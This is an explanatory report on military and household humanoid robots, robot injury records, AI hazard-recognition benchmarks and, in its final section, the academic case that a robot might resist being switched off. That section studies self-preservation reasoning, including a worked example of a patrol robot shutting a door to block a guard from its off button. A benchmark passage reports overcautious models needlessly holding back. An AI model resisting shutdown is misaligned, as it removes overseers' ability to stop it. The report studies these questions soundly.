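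The most detailed scenario comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese army's leading research institution. They modelled an attack in which six robots joined two assault teams and cleared a building room by room alongside soldiers. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, and the researchers based the scenario on equipment they thought might be available in five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons, when the robots could fire or how the robots would treat civilians. Those omissions matter more than the robots' shape because they leave unclear which decisions the machines would make.

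In July 2025, an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's official newspaper, argued that humanoid robots could move from supporting combat to a primary role. It also discussed how to authorise a robot to fire on a living target that a human had verified. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control.

The purchases Reuters traced are small. The army sought one humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 it set aside roughly $300,000 for equipment to collect and label sensor data for training humanoids. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled the tenders it found. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, advertises its Fuxi humanoid for sentry duty and reconnaissance, but also offers a teleoperation system so the robot doesn't have to make every decision itself.

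Military plans for humanoid robots owe much of their credibility to civilian industry. Chinese manufacturers accounted for about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures cited by Reuters. In August 2026, two days after robots danced, boxed and sprinted at the World Humanoid Robot Games, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, called for researchers to move such technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds. The US Army has launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. Both militaries are trying to adapt products that commercial industry developed first.

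### One company, two markets

Some companies sell to both soldiers and civilians, which might let military practice influence a domestic product directly. The best-known example is the American company iRobot. Soldiers used its PackBot to search caves in Afghanistan and deal with bombs in Iraq, while households bought its Roomba vacuum cleaner from 2002. A soldier steered the PackBot by remote control, but the Roomba cleaned the floor by itself. The Roomba had more independence than the PackBot because its mistakes did little harm. After iRobot sold its military business in 2016, its vacuum cleaners continued to gain autonomy and later learned to recognise and avoid objects such as cables.

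Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, wants to sell the same kind of humanoid robot, called Phantom, to factories and armies. It began with factories and warehouses, then turned towards defence during 2025. At least two employees quit over the change, according to a former employee quoted in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026).

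Phantom's abilities are modest so far. In Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, chief executive Sankaet Pathak says that Foundation has deployed about ten humanoids, some of which rack and unrack parts in car manufacturing. The company leases each for $100,000 a year. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* describes a visit during which Phantom was handling children's blocks so that Foundation could collect data on how it did so.

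Pathak says that Phantom is close to being able to learn a task from a few demonstrations. Hindustan Times judges this to be far from true autonomy, which would mean working for long periods in unfamiliar places with little human help. It isn't clear how often a person has to step in when a Phantom works in a factory, so outsiders can't tell how independent it is even there. In May the company released a video of the robot loading a mortar, but in a demonstration during a visit in July, the robot failed to complete the same task in 15 minutes, Focal News reports.

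Its founders want Phantom to do much more. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME story republished by The Independent (Uganda), quotes co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, as saying the aim was for Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". The human shape is central to this plan because armies already own rifles, vehicles and heavy machine guns designed for human bodies. Makers of household robots also argue for a human shape, because homes have stairs and door handles designed for people. A robot that can use everything in a kitchen could, in principle, also use many weapons.

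In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, LeBlanc says the most exciting military use so far has been aircraft maintenance, especially on drones. Foundation also plans to train Phantoms with the Marine Corps to place explosives on doors. In DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, Pathak says weapons tests could begin in 2027.

Foundation says it intends a human to approve any use of force. The Independent (Uganda) adds that Pentagon rules already require this, but the directive does not. But Pathak told the Washington Post, in the story carried by The Spokesman-Review, that in the longer term he would gradually reduce human involvement where speed is essential, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives.

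The old argument for letting a ship's anti-missile gun fire on its own is that incoming missiles leave little time for human approval. A robot entering a building may have just as little time, but it could meet a soldier, a child or someone trying to surrender, so unlike a ship's crew, its operators can't predict what it will shoot.

### What Foundation has only claimed

Foundation's best-known achievement, testing its Phantom robots in Ukraine, may not have happened. The company said it sent two Phantoms there in February 2026. Thubron writes in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* that Pathak told CNBC the tests had proved the robots could collect supplies. But the journalist Craig Smith, who accompanied the team, told Focal News that they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations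 took place. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

The Focal News story calls for caution because it is unsigned and comes from a small local site. Still, it cites two outsiders and a retreat by one of the founders, whereas the accounts of a successful trial rely on the company. Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії* reports that the Ukrainian and American defence ministries did not comment on the project.

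Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also spoken as if the achievement were still to come. Parakilas (2026) reports in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that in September he set a goal of the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* that he wants an assault without infantry within a year. The Ukrainian trial should count as a claim until better evidence appears.

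Reports also disagree about Foundation's federal contracts. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* describes a single contract, whereas TIME reported several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force totaling $24 million. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*, NBC Bay Area found at least $18 million in federal contracting data. Focal News found no $24 million award to Foundation in federal spending records, only four contracts held by its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, worth $3.22 million in total.

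Different counting methods may explain some of the gap. A contract's maximum value can be far larger than the amount the government has committed, and an announced figure may include partners' work. The Pentagon has evidently paid for some of the group's research, but the $24 million figure remains unconfirmed.

Accounts differ on how much Phantom MK-1 can carry, with Thubron's article giving about 20 kilograms, DonanımHaber 25 to 30 and Hindustan Times 40. Foundation once planned to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, a goal that Pathak now calls "pretty ambitious", and its San Francisco site can make 300 to 500 a year. He told Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* that he wanted to validate the technology in 2026 and scale it up in 2027. Giuseppe Loianno, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind what the market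 expects.

Cheaper machines could also make an armed humanoid unnecessary. Parakilas points out that wheeled and tracked robots, which Ukraine already uses to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, are simpler and cheaper than two-legged ones. Phantom MK-1 isn't waterproof, though Foundation says its successor will be.

Phantom therefore provides little evidence that autonomy has spread from weapons to workplaces. Its maker, Foundation, moved from factories to defence, and its robots still do simple work in both. The case does show that investors and officials see the two markets as one. Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. He says he invested because of pressure to surpass China.

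Military aims already influence the civilian market in another way. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, partly to build an industry it considered critical to "dominating on the battlefield". A robot is classed as foreign unless American-made components account for more than 65% of its cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Households may therefore get a different make of humanoid for military reasons, but the rule doesn't make the robot more autonomous.

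### Can software carry independence with it?

Software is easier to transfer than a robot's body, because a company can copy a model onto thousands of robots. Foundation collects data in warehouses and shipyards and uses it to train robots for war zones, according to Hindustan Times. This transfer from workplaces to war is the clearest documented link between its two businesses. A grip the model learns on a crate of car parts would also be useful for a crate of ammunition.

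Autonomy could spread from military robots to workplace robots. Foundation wants its robots on the front line partly to improve them through what TIME calls a "feedback loop" of real use. Suppose military robots learned to continue through a doorway after losing contact with their operator, and Foundation then sent the same updated model to its factory customers. A factory robot might also carry on when it should have stopped and waited, even though no one at the factory had chosen that behavior. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Foundation could prevent it by training separate models or testing each update for each use.

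General-purpose AI models could also make it easier to adapt a robot to a new use. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with a robot dog and a beach ball. The organisers randomly split eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude.

Each team had one day to get a robot dog to fetch the ball in three increasingly difficult ways. They first drove it with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to program it to find and fetch the ball without a person directing it.

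The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where there were several possible methods and some of the information online was wrong. The other team discarded the easiest method after reading an incorrect claim, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team managed the final task, though the Claude team's robot dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

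Claude did not help with everything. The team without it wrote its steering program faster, although the other team's version was easier to use because it streamed video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it a distraction, and trained its robot to look for a green ball, which was hard to find on green artificial grass.

With only one team in each condition, the experiment was too small to measure the effect of AI precisely, and a difference of a single task could reflect who was on which team. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. The difficulty of connecting to the hardware is still informative, because anyone who wants to give an existing robot a new job faces it, and a model that reduces it helps militias as well as hobbyists and warehouses.

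Anthropic also concludes that AI can often later do alone the tasks it helps people do today. It has since worked with Andon Labs to test whether AI models can fly a drone. In Project Fetch, however, people decided what the robot was for and wrote its program with Claude's help. The experiment supports the claim that robotic skill spreads through general software, but it did not test whether people give a robot more freedom in one setting because of what it does in another.

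### Police and border patrols

Police work lies between war and civilian life, so practices could pass from one to the other through it. In July 2016 a gunman who had killed five police officers in Dallas held out inside a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated them. It was apparently the first time that American police had used a robot to kill someone.

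The Dallas police changed the robot's purpose in a few hours without changing its autonomy. An officer drove it, and people decided to set off the explosives. Dallas is therefore a precedent for police using robots as weapons, but not for letting robots make decisions. The precedent did not lead smoothly to wider acceptance. In late 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

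Border patrol may be the next test. LeBlanc told TIME that Foundation was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about using Phantom on the southern border. Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, reports that the department was meeting humanoid companies in August but any contracts were some way off. A patrol robot would meet mostly civilians, so its rules of use would be closer to a security guard's than to a missile battery's. If the department bought a machine that soldiers had tested, it would have to decide whether to keep the army's settings for approval and supervision.

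The stadium operation in Haiti was closer to policing than the soldiers' involvement suggests, because the national police took part and the opponents were gangs, not another country's army. Soldiers have now used armed robots in a city against people the police would ordinarily deal with. The link between military and police robots is therefore more than conjecture, although the robots in Haiti may have had no more independence than the one in Dallas.

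### Do people get used to it?

Habit fits the idea of creep best, but it is the hardest route to document. Someone who has lived with a robot vacuum cleaner for years may be less troubled by a humanoid working alone in the kitchen, and might then accept a robot guard at the office or an autonomous weapon abroad. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to show that their experience in one setting changed what they accepted in another.

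Project Fetch is a small example of how fast habits form within one setting. Anthropic's coding tool had been available for only six months at the time of the experiment, yet every member of the team without Claude said it felt strange to work without it. Some felt that their coding skills had become less sharp. But these were employees of an AI company using the same tool for the same job, so their experience doesn't show that people who get used to an assistant at work will also accept an armed robot in the street.

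People also argue by analogy, which is easier to observe. LeBlanc presents humanoid soldiers as an extension of drones. He told CBN that a landmine already kills anyone who touches it, friend or enemy, so adding AI would only improve on such weapons. He uses a widely condemned weapon as the standard to beat. A robot could be more selective than a mine and still make unacceptable mistakes, especially because it can search for people.

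Ryan Gariepy, who founded the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics in 2009, warns of the stakes in letting AI make life-and-death decisions by asking whether people would let a robot manage all their email. The comparison is persuasive only as long as they would hesitate. If people become comfortable with software that answers their messages, the same comparison could make armed robots seem more acceptable, even though a reliable email program is little evidence that a weapon would be reliable.

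Some robot makers' familiarity with robots made them more worried about weapons, and they organised in response. Gariepy made Clearpath the first company in its industry to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons, and several leading robot makers promised in 2022 not to arm their machines.

### The case for separate causes

Civilian robots may be gaining independence for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as the cost of labour. At $100,000 a year, a Phantom that works 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time shift, costs its user $50 an hour. If a person has to watch or steer it all the time, the user also pays that person's wages and saves nothing. If one person can supervise ten robots, supervision costs a tenth as much per robot. A factory owner therefore has a strong reason to want robots that need less attention.

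Cheaper robots would strengthen this incentive. Foundation hopes to build a Phantom for less than $20,000 by the end of 2027. It may well miss that target, as it missed earlier ones, but any fall in hardware prices makes the supervisor's wages a larger share of the total cost. Saving those wages is reason enough for a warehouse to remove the operator, even without the jamming that gives armies in Ukraine a reason to remove operators from drones.

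Better AI is the other cause, and it comes largely from commercial research. In 2018, years before the present wave of humanoids, Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* described expertise in autonomous systems shifting from military to commercial organisations. It warned that a ban on military autonomy might be impractical because similar or better technology could be available commercially. The models that now let robots follow spoken instructions support this account, since developers usually build them from networks trained on ordinary text and images.

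This explanation fits the history better than the claim that autonomy starts in weapons and spreads to homes. The Roomba worked alone while soldiers were still steering PackBots. Clearpath rejected autonomous weapons and later developed self-driving vehicles for factories. Foundation started with factories and brought its data to the military. Manufacturers would still want robots that could work a night shift without an operator even if every army stopped buying autonomous weapons.

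Separate causes can still reinforce each other. American military funding contributed to the design of consumer robot dogs, and larger military orders could make humanoids cheaper for civilian buyers too. A company that sells to both military and civilian customers also has an incentive to maintain one model instead of two. That makes Pathak's plan to taper human approval worth watching. If Foundation loosened the controls for soldiers and left the same settings in the version it leased to factories, the factory robots could also act with less human approval.

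## How can an obedient robot still be dangerous?

A robot can hurt someone while following its instructions. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a registry of accidents, describes a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, the area in which industrial arms work, to adjust a sensor. The operator then restarted the machines at the worker's request, and the worker watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into the space around one of the arms, which came down and struck the worker's head. The entry mentions no malfunction, and the arm was apparently repeating a movement it had just made twice.

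An obedient robot, one that follows its program or instructions, can still do harm if an instruction leaves out something important, if the robot misjudges its surroundings, if it moves with too much force, or if the person watching reacts too slowly. Homes lack the fences used in factories, so preventing such harm there depends more on the robot's own judgment.

### The same movement over a mug and over a hand

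Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, explains in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that pouring boiling water from a kettle involves the same tilt, flow and path whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A developer can forbid a chatbot to give out bomb recipes, but can't forbid a robot to pour, because making tea requires pouring. Whether the movement is safe depends on what is under the spout, and that can change after the robot starts to pour.

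Instructions cause trouble for a similar reason. Rachman and colleagues begin their account of robot safety with a request from an imagined care home in 2036: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The request gives no temperature, and water that feels pleasantly hot to a healthy adult may scald someone frail. A human carer would fill in the missing detail without thinking. A robot could ask, but people would soon tire of a helper that asked about every bath and cup of tea, so its maker has a commercial reason to let it guess.

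### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a very reliable robot makes many mistakes if it moves often enough. Rachman and colleagues point out that if a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, it will make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as dropping a sock. The same calculation can apply to dangerous mistakes, although the figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

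Suppose a robot makes 100 errors a day, and one error in 1,000 could injure someone. The robot would make one dangerous error every ten days on average. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would make 100 dangerous errors a day.

To hold that fleet to one dangerous error a year, its makers would have to cut the error rate to about 3 in 10 million movements, roughly 36,500 times lower than that of a robot that is right 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day each, the 1,000 robots make 3.65 billion movements a year. If one error in 1,000 is dangerous, the fleet can make only 1,000 errors a year, an average of one per robot, including harmless errors such as dropping a sock.

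The makers could also reduce the share of errors that are dangerous. If a robot were lighter and slower, and only one in a million of its errors injured someone, the same fleet could make about 3 errors in every 10,000 movements and still meet the target. This is one reason to improve the robot's body and the safeguards that don't rely on its AI model, as well as the model itself.

The calculation doesn't account for dangerous errors that injure nobody because the room is empty. It also leaves out the way errors cluster. Robots that run the same model are likely to fail in the same situations, so an unfamiliar kettle could cause errors across a whole fleet in the same week. A successful demonstration is weak evidence about errors this rare, because someone would have to watch one robot for about a year to expect to see a single error.

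### Why watching is not enough

Having a person watch the robots helps less than it might seem. If the 99% robots did all their movements in an eight-hour shift, a person supervising ten of them would face 1,000 errors, or one about every 29 seconds. On the same illustrative figures, only one of those errors could injure someone, and the supervisor would have to spot it among the harmless ones. If the robots were much better, the supervisor would probably stop paying close attention after months in which nothing went wrong.

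A person may also have too little time to stop the robot. A robot hand moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in half a second, and a person could easily need that long to notice the danger and press a button. A remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive.

A remote operator's mistake can make an obedient robot dangerous, as a pending lawsuit may illustrate. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, a parking attendant at Arizona State University alleges that a six-wheeled delivery robot made by Starship Technologies reversed into her in September 2023, when she was 73, and caused permanent injuries. Arizona law requires someone to monitor such robots and be able to take control. The complaint alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, and in the second case the robot would have been obeying the operator.

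### What injury records show

Official records of robot injuries mostly concern industrial arms. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* describes a study at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US workplace safety research agency, that identified 41 robot-related deaths of American workers between 1992 and 2017. A robot struck the worker in 78% of cases, often during maintenance, and 83% of cases involved robots fixed in place.

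*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, found 77 robot-related cases from 2015 to 2022 among the severe, non-fatal injuries that employers had reported to the US workplace safety regulator. It recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or arm, and measures to prevent finger amputations when contact does happen. A sensor that only detects a whole person in the robot's work area may miss a hand reaching in to free a jammed part.

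The largest set of cases comes from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which searched the state's compensation claims for words such as "robot" and "cobot". Three reviewers then read the descriptions of 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. About 85% of these involved no more than seven days away from work. The most common injuries were open wounds and bruises, and one claim was for a death.

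Annual claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, while the use of industrial robots grew. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. That is plausible, but they did not adjust for the number of robots or hours worked, and many factories closed for a time in 2020 during the pandemic. They also say that a rise in service-sector claims deserves attention, but the increase from six claims to eight is too small to distinguish from chance.

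"Robot-related" injuries include more than being hit by a robot. About a fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, such as a strained back from loading parts into a machine. In 19% of claims, the robot had no power at the time. A 2023 accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, may also have involved an unpowered robot. Today's General Counsel's *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (2025) describes a $51 million claim by a technician who alleges that an arm suddenly released while he was helping take apart a robot that had come off the production line.

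These records provide little evidence about robots that make their own decisions. In Ohio, 87% of claims involved arms fixed in place, and the reviewers classed only 34 of the 1,076 claims as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, although they couldn't classify about a fifth. The records may also miss cases. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that robot-related injuries have no standard codes, so it is hard to establish how often they occur. Factories seem to have become better at keeping people safe from fixed arms, but much of what they learned was about controlling the space around the machine, which a household can't do.

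### Humanoids that kick

The best-documented injury by a humanoid in 2025 and 2026 involved a robot under human control. On 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, China, with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). An employee was operating the robot by remote control and, according to a museum official, had misjudged the safe distance.

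Later reporting adds that the robot was a Unitree and staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public. The company that ran the exhibit settled with the family in August 2026, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026), and the museum still puts on robot performances. The kick was part of the routine and would have been harmless if the girl had been standing further away.

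A similar accident happened at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show. He wasn't seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react. A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region tripped and fell, then began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers, who backed away. The robots may just have been carrying out a kicking routine without taking account of who was in front of them, which is a simpler explanation than the one a viewer of the clown-wig video gave, that robots were "starting to turn on us already". NDTV gives no technical account of either incident.

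OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes another case, a test in which a G1 was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer and caused him pain. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the kick to a malfunction, but if the person it was copying had kicked, the robot was working as designed.

### Allegations at Figure AI, and robots in homes

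Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. He also alleges that the robot narrowly missed an employee and that Figure had no formal system for recording accidents and near misses, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm DDG.

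Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and his allegations are false. No court is known to have ruled on them, and none of these accounts reports an injury. If the allegation about near misses is true, it matters beyond Figure, because near misses are the main warning a company gets before the first serious injury, and a company that doesn't record them can't learn from them.

Humanoid robots have begun to enter homes. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, by a product liability lawyer, reports that Figure placed its third-generation robot in homes for testing in late 2025, with foam-padded limbs and sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Gruendel's skull-fracture allegation concerns the previous model, so it may not apply to this one. 1X sells a home robot called NEO for $20,000. It works by itself roughly 60 to 70% of the time, and a person in California wearing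 a virtual-reality headset helps with the rest. Mondaq warns that such machines may misread commands, topple, grip too hard or fail to tell a child from an adult.

These remain mostly predictions. A CLM article for people who handle insurance claims describes the first lawsuit over a serious injury by a home robot as still to come. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few homes have humanoids and people still do part of the robots' work.

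### Can robot models recognise danger?

Without an injury record to study, researchers have tested whether AI models notice physical danger described in words and shown in pictures. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses scenarios based on American hospital reports of injuries. In one, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Models had to identify the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict whether a given action would make things better or worse.

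The leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude's was 27% lower. Gemini's accuracy fell much less, but Google's researchers had used Gemini to help create the test, so its lead may be partly due to familiarity. The best score for predicting the effect of an action was 74%.

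Another part of the test gave models a robot's limits, such as a 10-kilogram maximum load per arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did better with more time to reason, and smaller, faster models generally did worse. This is a problem for robot makers, because a robot near a kettle has to respond quickly and may have to run a small model on its own computer. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), which had models explore homes and look for hazards, also found that they did far worse than humans, mainly because they failed to recognise the hazards.

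Newer models have a good deal of room for improvement. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks. Each task used either a single image or a sequence of two to eight images of a job in progress. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead under stated precautions, refuse, or ask for missing information. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To get full credit, it also had to explain the hazard and propose a workable next step.

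| Model | Fully correct, single image | Fully correct, sequence | Went ahead when it should not have, sequence | Held back needlessly, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 (for robots) | 33.5% | 16.9% | 53.4% | 24.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B (for robots) | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B (small model with safety training) | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

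Claude passed 56.1% of tasks, but many of its failures came from too much caution or an incomplete plan, so it wouldn't necessarily have hurt someone in the other 43.9%. The fairest comparison with people uses only the choice of response. Claude chose correctly for 72.6% of single images, while the majority vote of three experts who hadn't seen the answers matched the official answer in 94.0% of a sample.

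How often the models wrongly went ahead is closer to a measure of danger. Claude made this mistake in 3.4% of the sequences that called for precautions, a question, a refusal or human help. That rate can't be compared directly with the illustrative target of 3 errors in 10 million movements, because the researchers filled the test with hazards and most household movements involve none. The two general-purpose models made this mistake much less often than the two built for robots. But the robot models are also older or smaller, so the test doesn't show that specialising in robots made them worse.

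Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to take precautions and identified the risk, its plan failed 27.1% of the time. EmbodiSafety-4B, which was trained to be cautious, never wrongly went ahead, but it held back in 71.9% of the sequences where it should have carried on. A family annoyed by such a robot would be tempted to loosen its settings, and autonomy creep could begin that way.

No robot moved in any of these tests, and an AI system generated most of the pictures and videos. Judging danger in a real kitchen might be harder, because objects block the camera, or easier, because a robot can look again from another angle. Judging danger is also a different skill from resisting bad instructions, and Barez and his colleagues have got AI-run robots to accept harmful tasks.

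### What raises the risk

A wider range of tasks makes errors more likely and harder to foresee. A robot that only folds towels handles a limited set of objects, and its maker can test most of them. If its owner then asks it to cook, it has to deal with knives, hot oil and people reaching across the counter, and its record with towels is almost no help in predicting how it will do.

Greater force makes each error more serious. A home robot needs some strength, since one that can't lift a full pan can't help much with cooking. But developers can limit how fast it moves near people, and a robot that does only light work doesn't need arms strong enough to fracture a skull.

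The longer a robot runs unwatched, the more chances it has to make a mistake and the longer a mistake can continue. If a robot leaves a tap running, someone in the room can turn it off within seconds, but in an empty house the water may run until evening. A robot working alone also can't collide with anyone, so it is reasonable to leave a robot vacuum cleaner by itself. It isn't reasonable to leave a robot using a stove unattended in a building where people are asleep.

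Irreversible harm deserves more weight than its frequency alone would give it. In the Ohio data, six claims for permanent total disability made up about 0.6% of all claims but 49% of the cost. An overall error rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a dropped towel and a scalded hand as one error each. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for a robot sorting laundry but would be far too high for one pouring boiling water near a child.

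## Why might a robot resist being switched off?

An obedient robot may scald someone, but a person who reaches its off switch in time can end the danger. A robot that interfered with the switch would be harder to stop. According to the standard argument, a task that shutdown would leave unfinished is enough to make a robot do this, even if it has no fear of death or any other feeling. That argument works well for an idealised machine whose choices depend only on its task. How far it applies to real robots depends on what else guides their choices, which philosophers were still disputing in 2026.

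### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper, Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The speaker before him at the conference had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could do harm, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

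He reasons that the robot chooses whichever action it expects will win it the most games. It can't win any more games after it is switched off, so it avoids any action that would let someone turn it off. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point about a robot on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom claims that certain means would raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Much of the later dispute is about whether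 the second claim follows from the first.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but he thought they could be avoided. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Omohundro doubted, though, that simple barriers would work. In the talk, he considered ways to stop a system from rewriting its own code, such as locking it out of the code or giving it a kind of revulsion to the act. He argued that a capable system would treat either one as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to make the changes for it.

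### What interference is worth

Suppose a patrol robot values only finishing its round of a warehouse, with a finished round worth 1 and an unfinished one worth 0. If the robot leaves its off button alone, there is a 0.30 chance that a guard will press it before the round ends, so the round is worth 0.70 on average. If the robot interferes, perhaps by shutting a door between itself and the guard, the chance falls to 0.05 and the average rises to 0.95. Interfering adds 0.25, so the robot will do it whenever the time and battery charge it uses reduce the value by less than that.

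A robot gains more by interfering with the button when it loses more by stopping. If it could resume after an interruption, and a late round were worth 0.9, it would gain only 0.025 by interfering. If it lost nothing by stopping, it would gain nothing. The gain is also larger when people need to stop the robot more often. If the guard pressed the button on only 6% of rounds, the robot would gain just 0.01 by interfering.

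### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a general version of this result for any machine that acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, whether or not it really has them. The machine can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These choices differ only in how likely someone is to press the button.

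If a machine prefers what it expects to happen when its shutdown button is left unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. Giving it the opposite preference is not a good fix, because it would then reliably try to get the button pressed, and might misbehave until somebody shut it down.

The theorem makes six assumptions about the machine:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
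- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.

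In rough outline, the proof assumes that the machine is indifferent to tampering as such, so its three choices differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. It also assumes that the machine prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, so the machine picks the choice that provides it. The patrol robot fits this pattern, though in its case interference also has a downside.

A machine that didn't fit one of these assumptions might leave its off button alone, so designers can also use the list to look for a solution. But several of the assumptions are hard to give up. For example, a robot has to think at least one step ahead to be useful for making tea.

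Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build a machine with no preference about whether its off button is pressed. In one example, a machine discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three, because it prefers the long run with three to the long run with two.

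By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the machine prefers one run to the other, and the button can determine which it gets. This result also assumes that the machine can rank any two prospects or treat them as exactly equal.

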